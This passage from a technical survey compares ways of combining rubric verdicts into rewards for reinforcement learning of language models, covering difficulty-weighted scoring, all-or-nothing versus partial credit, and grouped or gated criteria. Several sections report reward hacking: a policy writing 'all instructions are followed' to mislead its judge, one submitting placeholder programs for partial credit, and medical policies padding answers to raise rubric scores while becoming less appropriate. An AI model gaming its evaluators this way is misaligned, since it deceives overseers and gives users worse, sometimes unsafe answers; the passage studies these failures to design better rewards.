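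| B | | met | met | 0.67 | 0.25 | +1 | +0.83 |
| C | met | | | 0.33 | −0.34 | −1 | −1.14 |
| D | | | met | 0.33 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.83 |

A and B meet the same number of criteria, but B fails the easy one, which is surprising for a good response and lowers B's estimate. C and D also tie on points, but D passes the hard criterion, which is surprising for a weak response and raises D's estimate.

Difficulty affects the order of responses with the normal curve but not with the logistic curve, another standard choice in testing. Yazdani and colleagues prove that passing one more criterion always raises the reward, so two responses can change places only if each passes a criterion the other fails. They also prove that one pass on a hard enough criterion can outweigh two passes on ordinary ones. In their example, with three criteria of equal discrimination, this happens once the hard criterion's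 difficulty passes about 3.9, where roughly 0.3% of responses would pass it.

A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so the method also works for rubrics it has not seen. During training, RRT alternates between estimating the quality of the current responses and adjusting the network to fit the verdicts on those responses.

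### What RRT changed in training

RRT had 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs than the weighted sum in every combination of three policies and four datasets. In a separate test, its share of tied pairs was only about 2 percentage points lower on each of two datasets, so fewer ties are unlikely to explain the whole training gain.

The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B on medical, science and general rubrics, with eight responses per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The scores are the weighted share of rubric points earned, averaged over the four datasets.

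| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum | 73.8 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| RRT, fixed network | 75.2 |
| RRT, network updated during training | 75.5 |

RRT with the updated network scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO, both on this measure and on the unweighted share of criteria met. DIVA scored below the weighted sum, but this test used pass/fail verdicts, and Cook and colleagues designed DIVA for graded scores. RRT's gain depended on the network. When the researchers instead took the difficulties from observed pass rates and set every discrimination to 1, RRT scored 73.8 and 73.9, about the same as the weighted sum.

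On the medical and science datasets, the researchers also sorted criteria by how often the untrained policy failed them. RRT led by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight difficulty bands, including every medium, hard and very hard band. Its responses were shorter than those from ordinary GRPO, so the lead did not come from writing more.

However, each condition had only one training run. The paper's confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs, and a second run could change a gap of 1.7 points. The advantage disappeared with two other policies, as RRT met 0.2 points fewer criteria than ordinary GRPO on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points more on Llama-3.1-8B.

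Yazdani and colleagues also tested how much judge errors change the advantages. They corrupted verdicts at a rate of 20% on a fixed 30% of the criteria and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean verdicts. RRT, with its parameters fitted to each rubric, was 3.0 to 7.0 points closer to the clean advantages than the plain share of criteria met, and it also beat POW3R and DIVA. The plain share was better by 0.8 to 1.2 points when errors affected all criteria equally or when the judge was lenient toward long responses. RRT can discount a few unreliable criteria by comparing them with reliable ones, which is impossible when all are unreliable.

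### Choosing which criteria to judge

The same model predicts how informative a verdict will be before the judge gives it. A verdict is most informative when the criterion's difficulty is close to the response's quality, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. For each response group, RRT selects the criterion with the most total information, has the judge check all responses against it, updates the quality estimates and selects the next criterion.

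On responses from trained policies, this procedure could leave 21% of the criteria unjudged and still produce advantages with a 95% correlation to those from the full rubric. Skipping criteria at random reached the same correlation with only 10% unjudged.

Judging half of the criteria during training gave scores within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. Ordinary GRPO scored 2.3 points lower when half the criteria were selected at random. On the medical and science datasets, judging took about half as long and a whole training step was 24% to 29% faster. These savings are more reliable than the 1.7-point gain, because the reduction in judge calls does not depend on the result of a single training run.

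### One quality or several

RRT assumes that the verdicts on a response are independent once its quality is known, so quality should be the only thing that links them. Yazdani and colleagues tested this and found that estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. The rest was concentrated among criteria with similar wording, so RRT still overcounts near-duplicate criteria.

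This supports the assumption less than it seems to, because it doesn't measure how strong the dependence is. In another test, the researchers hid one verdict and predicted it from the others. Given one response that passes a criterion and one that fails it, the prediction ranked the passing response higher 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. RRT did no better on this measure than a plain average of the other verdicts. The verdicts in these rubrics thus reflect a single quality, but it predicts the verdict on any one criterion only moderately well.

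The assumption that a single number can describe a response's quality fails when criteria conflict. A short sales email can't also include case studies and statistics, and a travel plan that suits one traveler may not suit another. A response that does well on one of the conflicting criteria does poorly on the other. The paper suggests that rubrics with explicit tradeoffs may need several quality values for each response.

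A criterion unrelated to the others causes a less visible problem. In the bicarbonate example, a response can calculate the dose correctly and still omit a warning about the risks of overcorrection. If responses with the warning do no better on the other criteria, the warning's fitted discrimination should be low, and it would hardly affect the reward. A penalty that pulls discrimination toward 1 limits this effect, but the warning's medical importance still has no influence on the fitted value.

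### Importance and usefulness as a signal

The methods that favor informative criteria differ in how much of the assigned weight they preserve.

Tyagi and colleagues keep most of the weight of a criterion that every response meets. Their limits allow the ratio between two weights in a category to change by a factor of at most 2.24. A criterion of weight 5 can fall to 3.35, which is still above the maximum of 3 for a criterion of weight 2 but below the maximum of 4.5 for a criterion of weight 3. The reduction does no harm while every response passes. If the policy later starts to fail the criterion, its weight recovers slowly, because the factor that scales it moves only a fifth of the way to its target per epoch.

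Variance weights have no such limit. If one of eight responses omits a vital warning and four include a heading, the variances are 0.11 and 0.25, so the warning gets less than half the heading's weight. Under RRT, by contrast, failing a criterion that most responses pass counts strongly against a response, provided the criterion has reasonable discrimination.

If every response fails a vital criterion, none of these weights can make that criterion distinguish between the responses. POW3R and DIVA even lower its weight, whereas *MetaRubric* and *Focal Reward* shift weight toward criteria that the policy keeps missing.

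RRT ignores the assigned points, yet its weighted score rose as much as its unweighted one, so the average scores show little sign that importance was lost. But an average over thousands of criteria can hide a rare, serious failure. A higher average also doesn't always mean more complete answers. On HealthBench, POW3R had the highest average score for all three policies, but the highest share of responses with a perfect score only for Qwen3-4B, at 5.4% against 4.6% for balanced categories. For Qwen3-8B, its share was 4.6%, against 4.8% for balanced categories. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 2.7%, against 2.6% for balanced categories and 2.8% for the plain weighted sum.

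## All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

A weighted sum lets a response make up for a missed criterion by meeting others, just as a strong mark in history can offset a weak one in chemistry in a grade average. Educational testing calls this compensatory scoring. An all-or-nothing reward uses conjunctive scoring, which requires a response to meet every criterion in the rubric. Driving licenses work the same way, since a candidate must pass both the theory test and the road test, and a perfect theory score does not make up for failing on the road.

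### Between a sum and a conjunction

With $K$ equally weighted pass/fail criteria, the two rules are

$$r_{\text{frac}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} v_j \qquad\qquad r_{\text{all}} = \prod_{j=1}^{K} v_j$$

The product is 1 only if every verdict is 1. Developers can also choose a reward between all-or-nothing and partial credit. A mixture, $\lambda\, r_{\text{all}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{frac}}$, gives partial credit plus a bonus for full compliance. Raising the fraction to a power, $r_{\text{frac}}^{\,\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, makes the reward rise more steeply near the top, and the result approaches the all-or-nothing rule as $\alpha$ grows. *RefineRL* (2026), a study of competitive programming, uses $\alpha = 2$ and counts only the tests that a program passes before its first failure.

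The table gives the rewards for a rubric of ten criteria.

| Rule | 5 met | 8 met | 9 met | 10 met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Squared fraction | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Half fraction, half all-or-nothing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the half-and-half mixture, the tenth criterion adds 0.55 and each of the others adds 0.05. Squaring spreads the increase more evenly, with the first criterion adding 0.01 and the tenth adding 0.19.

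### What one more criterion is worth

Suppose the policy meets criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others. A small improvement in $p_j$ then raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{sum}}]}{\partial p_j} = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{all}}]}{\partial p_j} = \prod_{k \neq j} p_k$$

When a reward sums the criteria, meeting one criterion adds a fixed amount, however the response does on the rest. Under an all-or-nothing reward, meeting a criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to the probability that the response meets all the others. With ten equally weighted criteria and a maximum reward of 1, meeting one criterion always adds 0.10 under the sum. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it adds 0.04 on average if the policy meets each of the other nine independently 70% of the time,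 and 0.39 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. The two gains are equal at about 77%.

The all-or-nothing reward also gives the policy the most incentive to improve its weakest criterion. Suppose a policy meets nine criteria 95% of the time and the tenth only half the time, each independently. Raising the tenth's pass rate by one percentage point raises the chance of reward by 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for any of the others. A sum rewards improvement equally on all ten, so the policy can keep gaining credit on whichever criteria are easiest.

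However, the all-or-nothing reward ignores the assigned weights. Under the rubric about the capital of France, with its criteria for a heading and a friendly closing, the bare answer "Paris" would earn 0, the same as a wrong answer. A response that misses one criterion also gains nothing by meeting the rest.

### How often a group contains a success

GRPO learns from an all-or-nothing reward only when some responses in a group meet every criterion and others do not. The table shows how often no response in a group of eight meets every criterion, assuming criteria and responses are independent.

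| Criteria | Pass rate for each | Responses that meet all | Groups of eight without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 70% | 2.8% | 80% |
| 20 | 70% | 0.08% | 99% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% | 35% |

With ten criteria, each met 70% of the time, rewarding the fraction of criteria met would give every response the same reward in only about one group in 27,000. Under the all-or-nothing reward, increasing the group size to 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, would reduce the share of groups with no success from 80% to 16%. In practice, some prompts are harder than others, so successes cluster on the easy ones and more groups contain none than the table shows.

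In the four-response example, every reward is 0 because even C misses a criterion. If a fifth response met every criterion, it would get an advantage of +2, and the other four, including both C and the response that met only one criterion, would each get −0.5.

All-or-nothing rewards can do worse on real rubrics than in the independent case. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* applied several reward formulas to the same 6,000 logged training responses, in 1,000 groups of six. An all-or-nothing reward would have been non-zero for 21 responses (0.35%), so at least 979 groups would have provided no learning signal. Responses that earned 0.92 of the available credit would have received 0. The judge's instructions may have contributed, because they treated each criterion as a correct answer that the response's final answer had to match.

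*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the all-or-nothing reward but changes the prompt. The method takes a response that misses some constraints, deletes those constraints from the instruction, and trains on the pair as a success with a reward of 1. It replays two failures this way for every six responses to an instruction. It selects mainly varied failures early in training, and later those that met most of the constraints. The method works only on constraints that the user wrote into the prompt. It can't delete the warning about overcorrection from the bicarbonate question, because only the rubric mentions it.

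### Strict rewards for following instructions

The most direct comparison of the two rules on a large model comes from Meta's *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with rubrics written by human experts, which average six to ten criteria depending on the category. It also describes a training method, RIFL, and applies it to Llama 4 Maverick. One model, fine-tuned on expert examples, writes the training rubrics, and another, fine-tuned on human verdicts, acts as the judge. Fine-tuning raised the judge's F1 score against human labels from 0.515 to 0.728.

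The policy scored 51.4% on the benchmark before training. Training with the all-or-nothing reward raised its score to 58.1%, compared with 55.7% for an equal mixture of the all-or-nothing and fraction rewards and 53.6% for the fraction reward alone.

He and colleagues call this ablation preliminary, and some of its numbers look unreliable. The mixture's scores in the benchmark's three categories average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, which would put it below the fraction. The fraction appears to have lowered the score on complex single-turn instructions by 11 points and raised the score on instructions carried over from earlier turns by 13. Swapping those two entries would give an ordinary pattern with the same average. Neither problem affects the all-or-nothing reward's lead over the fraction.

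The benchmark counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion, so the winning reward was also the test metric. He and colleagues mention this match as a likely reason for the result. They also suggest that errors in single verdicts add noise to a fractional reward. A third reason may be two criteria that they added to every rubric after the policy began writing remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. One of them forbids such remarks. In a rubric of ten criteria, a response that breaks it loses a tenth of the fractional reward but the entire all-or-nothing reward.

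*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) provides a check on the first explanation because it reports both the share of responses that meet every constraint and the share of constraints met. It compares the all-or-nothing reward with the fractional reward on three policies with three to seven billion parameters, trained on the 16,000 instructions collected by Zhang, Yao and colleagues. Programs check constraints such as length, and a judge checks those such as tone. The all-or-nothing reward led in 9 of 12 comparisons on the main scores of four benchmarks. It also led in 6 of 9 comparisons on the share of constraints met, although the fractional reward should have had an advantage there because it matches the metric.

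The differences were often small. On AdvancedIF, the all-or-nothing reward changed the share of fully correct responses by +1.3, +1.2 and −1.0 points relative to the fractional reward, compared with +4.5 in the Meta experiment. The all-or-nothing reward had its largest leads, 8 points on the benchmark IFEval and 10 on MulDimIF, with Llama3.2-3B, whose training with the fractional reward became unstable partway through. *Rubrics to Tokens* attributes the instability to ambiguity, since two responses can earn the same fractional reward by meeting different constraints.

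### The same comparison without a judge

The same choice arises in code generation, where a program runs the tests, so judge errors don't affect the reward. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, rewarded policies either for passing all tests or for the share of tests passed. They trained three models with four to seven billion parameters for 768 steps, using 16 programs per problem.

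With GRPO, rewarding the share of tests passed brought faster progress early on, but the lead disappeared. At the end of training, a single program from the main model passed all tests 40.9% of the time with partial credit and 40.6% without it. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 44.2% with partial credit and 46.4% without it. When the policy had 16 attempts at each problem, partial credit did worse than the all-or-nothing reward by 1.7 to 2.3 points in all four combinations of model and algorithm. Giving more weight to hard tests didn't help, and neither did switching from partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training.

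Partial credit did separate the programs, as 77.5% of the groups with any difference in reward contained at least three different values. Li and colleagues conclude that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to correct, because a crude program can pass most tests while a sound one with a small bug can fail many. In a group without a fully correct program, the updates then point in different directions and largely cancel out.

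Partial credit can also reward useless behavior. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a policy that earned 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. The policy learned to submit "drafts" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". This policy scored lower on two test sets than a comparison model from the same project.

### The case for partial credit

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue for partial credit on the ground that early in training nearly every response is imperfect, so only intermediate rewards can rank them. They add that a sum averages out independent errors in the verdicts. If each normalized criterion score has an error variance of $\tau^2$, the reward has a variance of

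$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of equally weighted criteria that would average out the noise as well as the weighted criteria do. For weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, it is 5.9. An all-or-nothing reward doesn't average out noise this way, so a single wrong verdict can turn a 1 into a 0.

In the experiment, a large model turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a source passage and 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, generated 32 responses per question without seeing the passage. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, saw the passage and the rubric and scored each criterion from 0 to its weight. The reward was the normalized sum of these scores.

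On held-out questions, the average reward was 26.1% before training, 41.8% for a model that had learned from example answers, and 71.7% after GRPO. The trained policy also improved on tests unrelated to the documents:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition math) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

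The same judge produces the held-out reward and the training signal, so part of the rise in held-out reward could come from the policy exploiting that judge. The outside tests avoid this problem but provide only weak evidence. The untrained policy did no better than guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, and the gain on Diamond amounts to 16 of its 198 questions. Bhattarai and colleagues report a single training run and did not compare it with an all-or-nothing reward. An all-or-nothing reward would probably have failed here, because a policy that independently met each of seven criteria 26% of the time would meet them all in about one response in 12,000.

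The study of heart questions combines partial credit with extra reward for full satisfaction. Its policy has 14 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B judges each criterion separately. Let $s$ be the share of positive points earned and $\rho$ the share of negative points incurred. The "hybrid" reward is

$$r = \max(0,\; 15s - 4.5\rho) + 5\cdot[\text{all positive criteria met, no negative ones}]$$

Without negative criteria, this is a mixture of three quarters fraction and one quarter all-or-nothing, multiplied by 20. With 18 equal criteria, each of the first 17 adds 0.83 points and the last adds 5.83. The "complexity-aware" reward uses a power and a bonus for long rubrics, where $n$ is the number of criteria:

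$$r = 20\,\hat s^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right), \qquad \hat s = \max(0,\; s - 0.5\rho)$$

On 500 held-out heart questions from HealthBench, the hybrid reward raised accuracy from 36.2% to 49.8%, and the complexity-aware reward raised it to 50.2%. Policies trained with the two methods of Gunjal and colleagues reached 39.6% with explicit aggregation and 41.2% with implicit aggregation.

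The paper credits much of the gain to the bonus for long rubrics, which is meant to make harder prompts count for more. But all six responses to a prompt share the same rubric, so the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same factor, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes it. The remaining exponent of 1.2 gives a reward close to a plain sum. On the logged responses, this reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of positive points.

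Explicit aggregation also gives partial credit, so partial credit itself can't explain the ten-point gap. The methods differ in their weights and in how they treat negative criteria. The two better policies also took about 10 seconds per answer instead of 6, which suggests longer answers. The KMed-31B developers found that longer answers raise plain HealthBench scores. The paper's significance tests cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

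### What decides between them

The starting success rate explains much of the disagreement. Before training, Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion on 51% of the benchmark prompts. At that rate, a group of eight responses almost always contains both successes and failures, so the strict reward loses little signal. On the heart questions, a strict reward would have given the model almost no successes to learn from.

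Under all-or-nothing rewards, a policy needs a higher pass rate on each criterion to succeed equally often on a longer rubric. For one response in ten to meet every criterion, the policy has to meet each one 63% of the time with 5 criteria, 79% with 10 and 89% with 20. At that success rate, 43% of groups of eight responses contain no success.

The choice between all-or-nothing rewards and partial credit depends on how the pass rate varies between criteria, not only on its average. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows how partial credit can trap a policy on responses that are half right. Suppose a policy meets one constraint 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, independently. Then 1% of its responses meet both and 49% meet only the first. If each constraint met earns 0.5, the average reward is 0.26.

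In a simplified version of Shang and colleagues' model that treats each kind of response as a single output, the pull toward an output is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. For fully right responses, which meet both constraints, this is 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074. For half-right responses, which meet only the first, it is 0.49 × 0.24 = 0.118, or 16 times as much, so the policy moves toward them. As they take over, the average reward approaches 0.5, and progress stalls because half-right responses no longer score above the average. By then, fully right responses have become rarer. With an all-or-nothing reward, the average is 0.01 and only fully right responses exceed it. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay from partial credit can be arbitrarily long if fully right responses are rare enough at the start.

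They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried the same two constraints. When the policy started out much better at one constraint, partial credit could teach it only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When it started out about equally good at both, either reward tended to work. They also report a case where the starting rates differed widely but partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Their proof assumes that training sees every possible output, but with a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight sampled outputs would contain no success.

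The choice also depends on whether a partly right response has any value. A program that fails a test may be useless, and a file in the wrong format may break the software that reads it. A medical answer that omits one optional detail is still useful, but strengths elsewhere can't make up for some other omissions. A clinician reviewed 56 answers from the best policy for heart questions and rated 34 acceptable. Eight carried a risk of serious or life-threatening harm if a patient acted on them without further advice, and five missed a needed emergency referral. The policy's highest average rating was for patient communication, and if the ratings are summed, good communication can offset a missing referral.

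The bicarbonate rubric mixes both kinds of criteria. A wrong dose is dangerous however good the explanation, while failing to interpret the base deficit only makes an answer less complete. Summing the scores lets good explanations offset a wrong dose, and an all-or-nothing reward penalizes both faults equally.

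## Grouped criteria, gates and prerequisites

Some reward rules fall between a plain sum and a full threshold, because they let a response make up for some faults but not others. A rule can group criteria that must all be met together. It can also use a gate, which sets the reward to zero when an essential criterion fails. Or it can reduce the credit for one criterion when a more basic one fails.

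### How easy criteria make up for a decisive one

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) illustrates compensation with a memo that must recommend whether to freeze a system for external review. A badly weighted rubric gives 5 points each for the correct filename, a reported error figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for the recommendation. A memo that meets every criterion except the recommendation scores 15/16, or 0.94. A better rubric gives the recommendation 5 points, the error figure 3 and the filename 1, so the same memo scores 4/9, or 0.44.

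*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the effect of compensation on a medical policy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a weighted sum of pass/fail verdicts, with around 30 criteria per prompt. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the policy on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage, the score that most papers report, uses the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

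Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One of those criteria is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

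Two judges also compared medical answers without seeing a rubric. Among pairs where each judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94% of the time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that strong judges preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained one without it. They attributed this to rubrics that omit important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the sum is also a cause, because it gives each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can add as many points as a reminder to drink water, which the policy can include very easily.

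### Reading the incentive before training

The researchers tested a prediction of this argument without training anything. They took the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical prompts, edited each answer to imitate what trained policies do, and scored it again. The table shows the average change in reward on a 100-point scale. "Grouped" means the same criteria, word for word, in groups that must be met in full. ProRubric, the paper's own method, also rewrites the groups.

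| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
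| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The last row shows that changes of about one point mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer gains 7.3 points by naming an item and loses 0.9 by deleting the key recommendation, so doing both raises its score. Grouping removes the gain from naming an item.

No rule deducts much for the missing recommendation. With around 30 criteria, missing one lowers a sum by only about three points. Under grouping, an answer that has already failed the relevant group loses nothing more, which probably explains why even ProRubric deducts only 2.2 points.

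### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric divides the criteria into two to five groups, which the paper calls dimensions. In clinical triage, these typically cover ruling out dangerous causes, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. Let $q_i$ be 1 if a response complies with criterion $i$, meaning that it meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. For dimensions $D_1, \ldots, D_K$, the reward is

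$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in D_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in D_k} |w_i|$$

A dimension earns its whole weight or nothing, and the reward adds up the dimensions. If the policy complies with criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, a small improvement in $p_i$ raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in D_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

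Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria in two dimensions of five, and a dimension earns reward only when all five of its criteria are met. If the policy meets each criterion independently 30% of the time, meeting one more adds only 0.004 to the reward on average. At 70% it adds 0.12, and at 90% it adds 0.33, whereas under a plain sum it always adds 0.10. Grouping therefore gives little reward for an isolated criterion and a lot for the last unmet criterion in a dimension. It also loses less signal than a threshold requiring all ten criteria. At a pass rate of 70%, about 5% of groups of eight responses would earn no reward under grouping, compared with 80% under the threshold.

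Grouping has the side effect that individual weights within a dimension no longer matter, so the quality of the result depends on which criteria are grouped together. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric is split into three dimensions. The first contains the formula, the calculation and the patient's values, with a total weight of 11. The second contains the dose of 150 mEq, the reason for a partial correction and the overcorrection warning, with a total weight of 10. The third contains the interpretation of the base deficit, with a weight of 2. A response that recommends 300 mEq but is otherwise perfect scores 0.77 under the sum and 13/23, or 0.57, under grouping. A response whose only error is omitting the warning scores 0.95 under the sum and also 0.57 under grouping.

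Grouping also can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, such as burying the decision or suggesting an unnecessary test. ProRubric therefore ends each dimension with a failure clause, a sentence that describes when the dimension fails and loses its credit, regardless of the rest of the response.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the dimensions once per prompt, before training. In one example, a user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric groups them into four weighted dimensions: emergency recognition (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails emergency recognition if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The training judge reads each description and passes or fails the dimension as a whole, so the judge, rather than a later formula, combines the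 criteria within each dimension.

### What restored appropriateness and what did not

The researchers trained the same policy on variants of the reward, with three runs per variant. Every row below except the first comes from reinforcement learning on the same medical prompts.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
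| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for all criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
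| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the loss. Reweighting the criteria did not help either. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave needless tests a small penalty. Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points, about a third of the loss.

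Strict conjunction was not necessary, since a version that scored each dimension from 0 to 3 did about as well as the pass/fail version. A judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, without grouping the criteria, also matched ProRubric and varied much less between runs. In all these variants, no criterion earns points on its own. With a single dimension, about two thirds of the response groups were uniform, which may explain the lower coverage.

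The choice of criteria also matters, not only how they are aggregated. In another experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, with the weight of an average ProRubric dimension, that required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. With this criterion, the weighted sum reached 34.2 for appropriateness, almost as much as grouping achieved, and its coverage rose to 33.7. ProRubric rose to 43.1. The researchers left the criterion out of their method because it is nearly the same as the physician criteria in the test. The result still supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that missing criteria contribute to the problem.

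A penalty for drifting away from the untrained policy also changed the balance between appropriateness and coverage. At a moderate strength, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. At four times that strength, the weighted sum's appropriateness recovered to 49.3, and its coverage was 28.4. The paper describes the stronger penalty as stopping learning, although a small gain in coverage remained.

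### Where grouping falls short

ProRubric's appropriateness remained 17 points below that of the untrained policy. With Qwen3-8B the gap was again about 17 points (45.8 against 62.5). The score still sums the dimensions, so the policy can compensate for one dimension with another. In the car accident example, a response that fails emergency recognition but satisfies the other three dimensions earns 174/233, or about 0.75.

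The size of the benefit also depends on the evaluator. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote ProRubric's dimensions and scored the results, although a version with dimensions from another model scored within two points on appropriateness. GPT-5.6-luna also scored ProRubric above the weighted sum, 20.3 to 14.4, but scored the unrewritten groups higher than both, at 22.4. When the two judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained policy, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained policy in 80% of the pairs where its preference was consistent.

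To compare domains, the researchers scored responses to 200 prompts in each domain on four general criteria, including whether the response avoids unnecessary material. The table shows the change from the untrained policy, averaged over three runs.

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

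In science, grouping the original criteria or asking for one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The science criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy, so merely naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 test edits. The policy's responses instead became less appropriate because they added relevant material that nobody had requested. Grouping also did worse when breadth was the goal, with ProRubric scoring 61.1 on ResearchQA and the weighted sum 62.9. Across seven benchmarks, ProRubric's average lead was 1.3 points at four billion parameters and 1.8 at eight billion.

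A grouped criterion is also harder to judge, because the judge has to confirm every part. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 verdicts in which a training judge gave credit that three stronger judges all denied. In 32.9% of them, the criterion required two things and the training judge accepted one as enough. A program that multiplies separate verdicts would avoid this error, but ProRubric relies on the judge to check that every part is met.

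### A gate on an essential criterion

Grouping treats all criteria in a dimension alike, while a gate makes the rest of the reward depend on one criterion. In the four-response example, criterion 1 has the highest weight, and only response B fails it. The table compares a gate on criterion 1 with a dimension containing criteria 1 and 2. Each cell gives the reward, with the advantage in parentheses.

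| Response | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Criteria 1 and 2 grouped | Gate on criterion 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 (−0.73) | 0 (−0.76) | 0.4 (−0.16) |
| B | 2, 4 | 0.4 (−0.73) | 0.1 (−0.48) | 0 (−1.41) |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 0.9 (+1.70) | 0.9 (+1.72) | 0.9 (+1.41) |
| D | 1, 4 | 0.5 (−0.24) | 0.1 (−0.48) | 0.5 (+0.16) |

The gate lowers B's reward to 0, which breaks the tie with A and turns D's advantage positive. Grouping ranks A, which meets the most important criterion, below B, which misses it, and a developer would want the opposite here.

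A gate has no effect when every response in a group passes it, but it removes the whole signal when every response fails. If the policy meets the gated criterion 25% of the time, every response fails in 10% of groups of eight, and the update can't reward progress on the other criteria in those groups.

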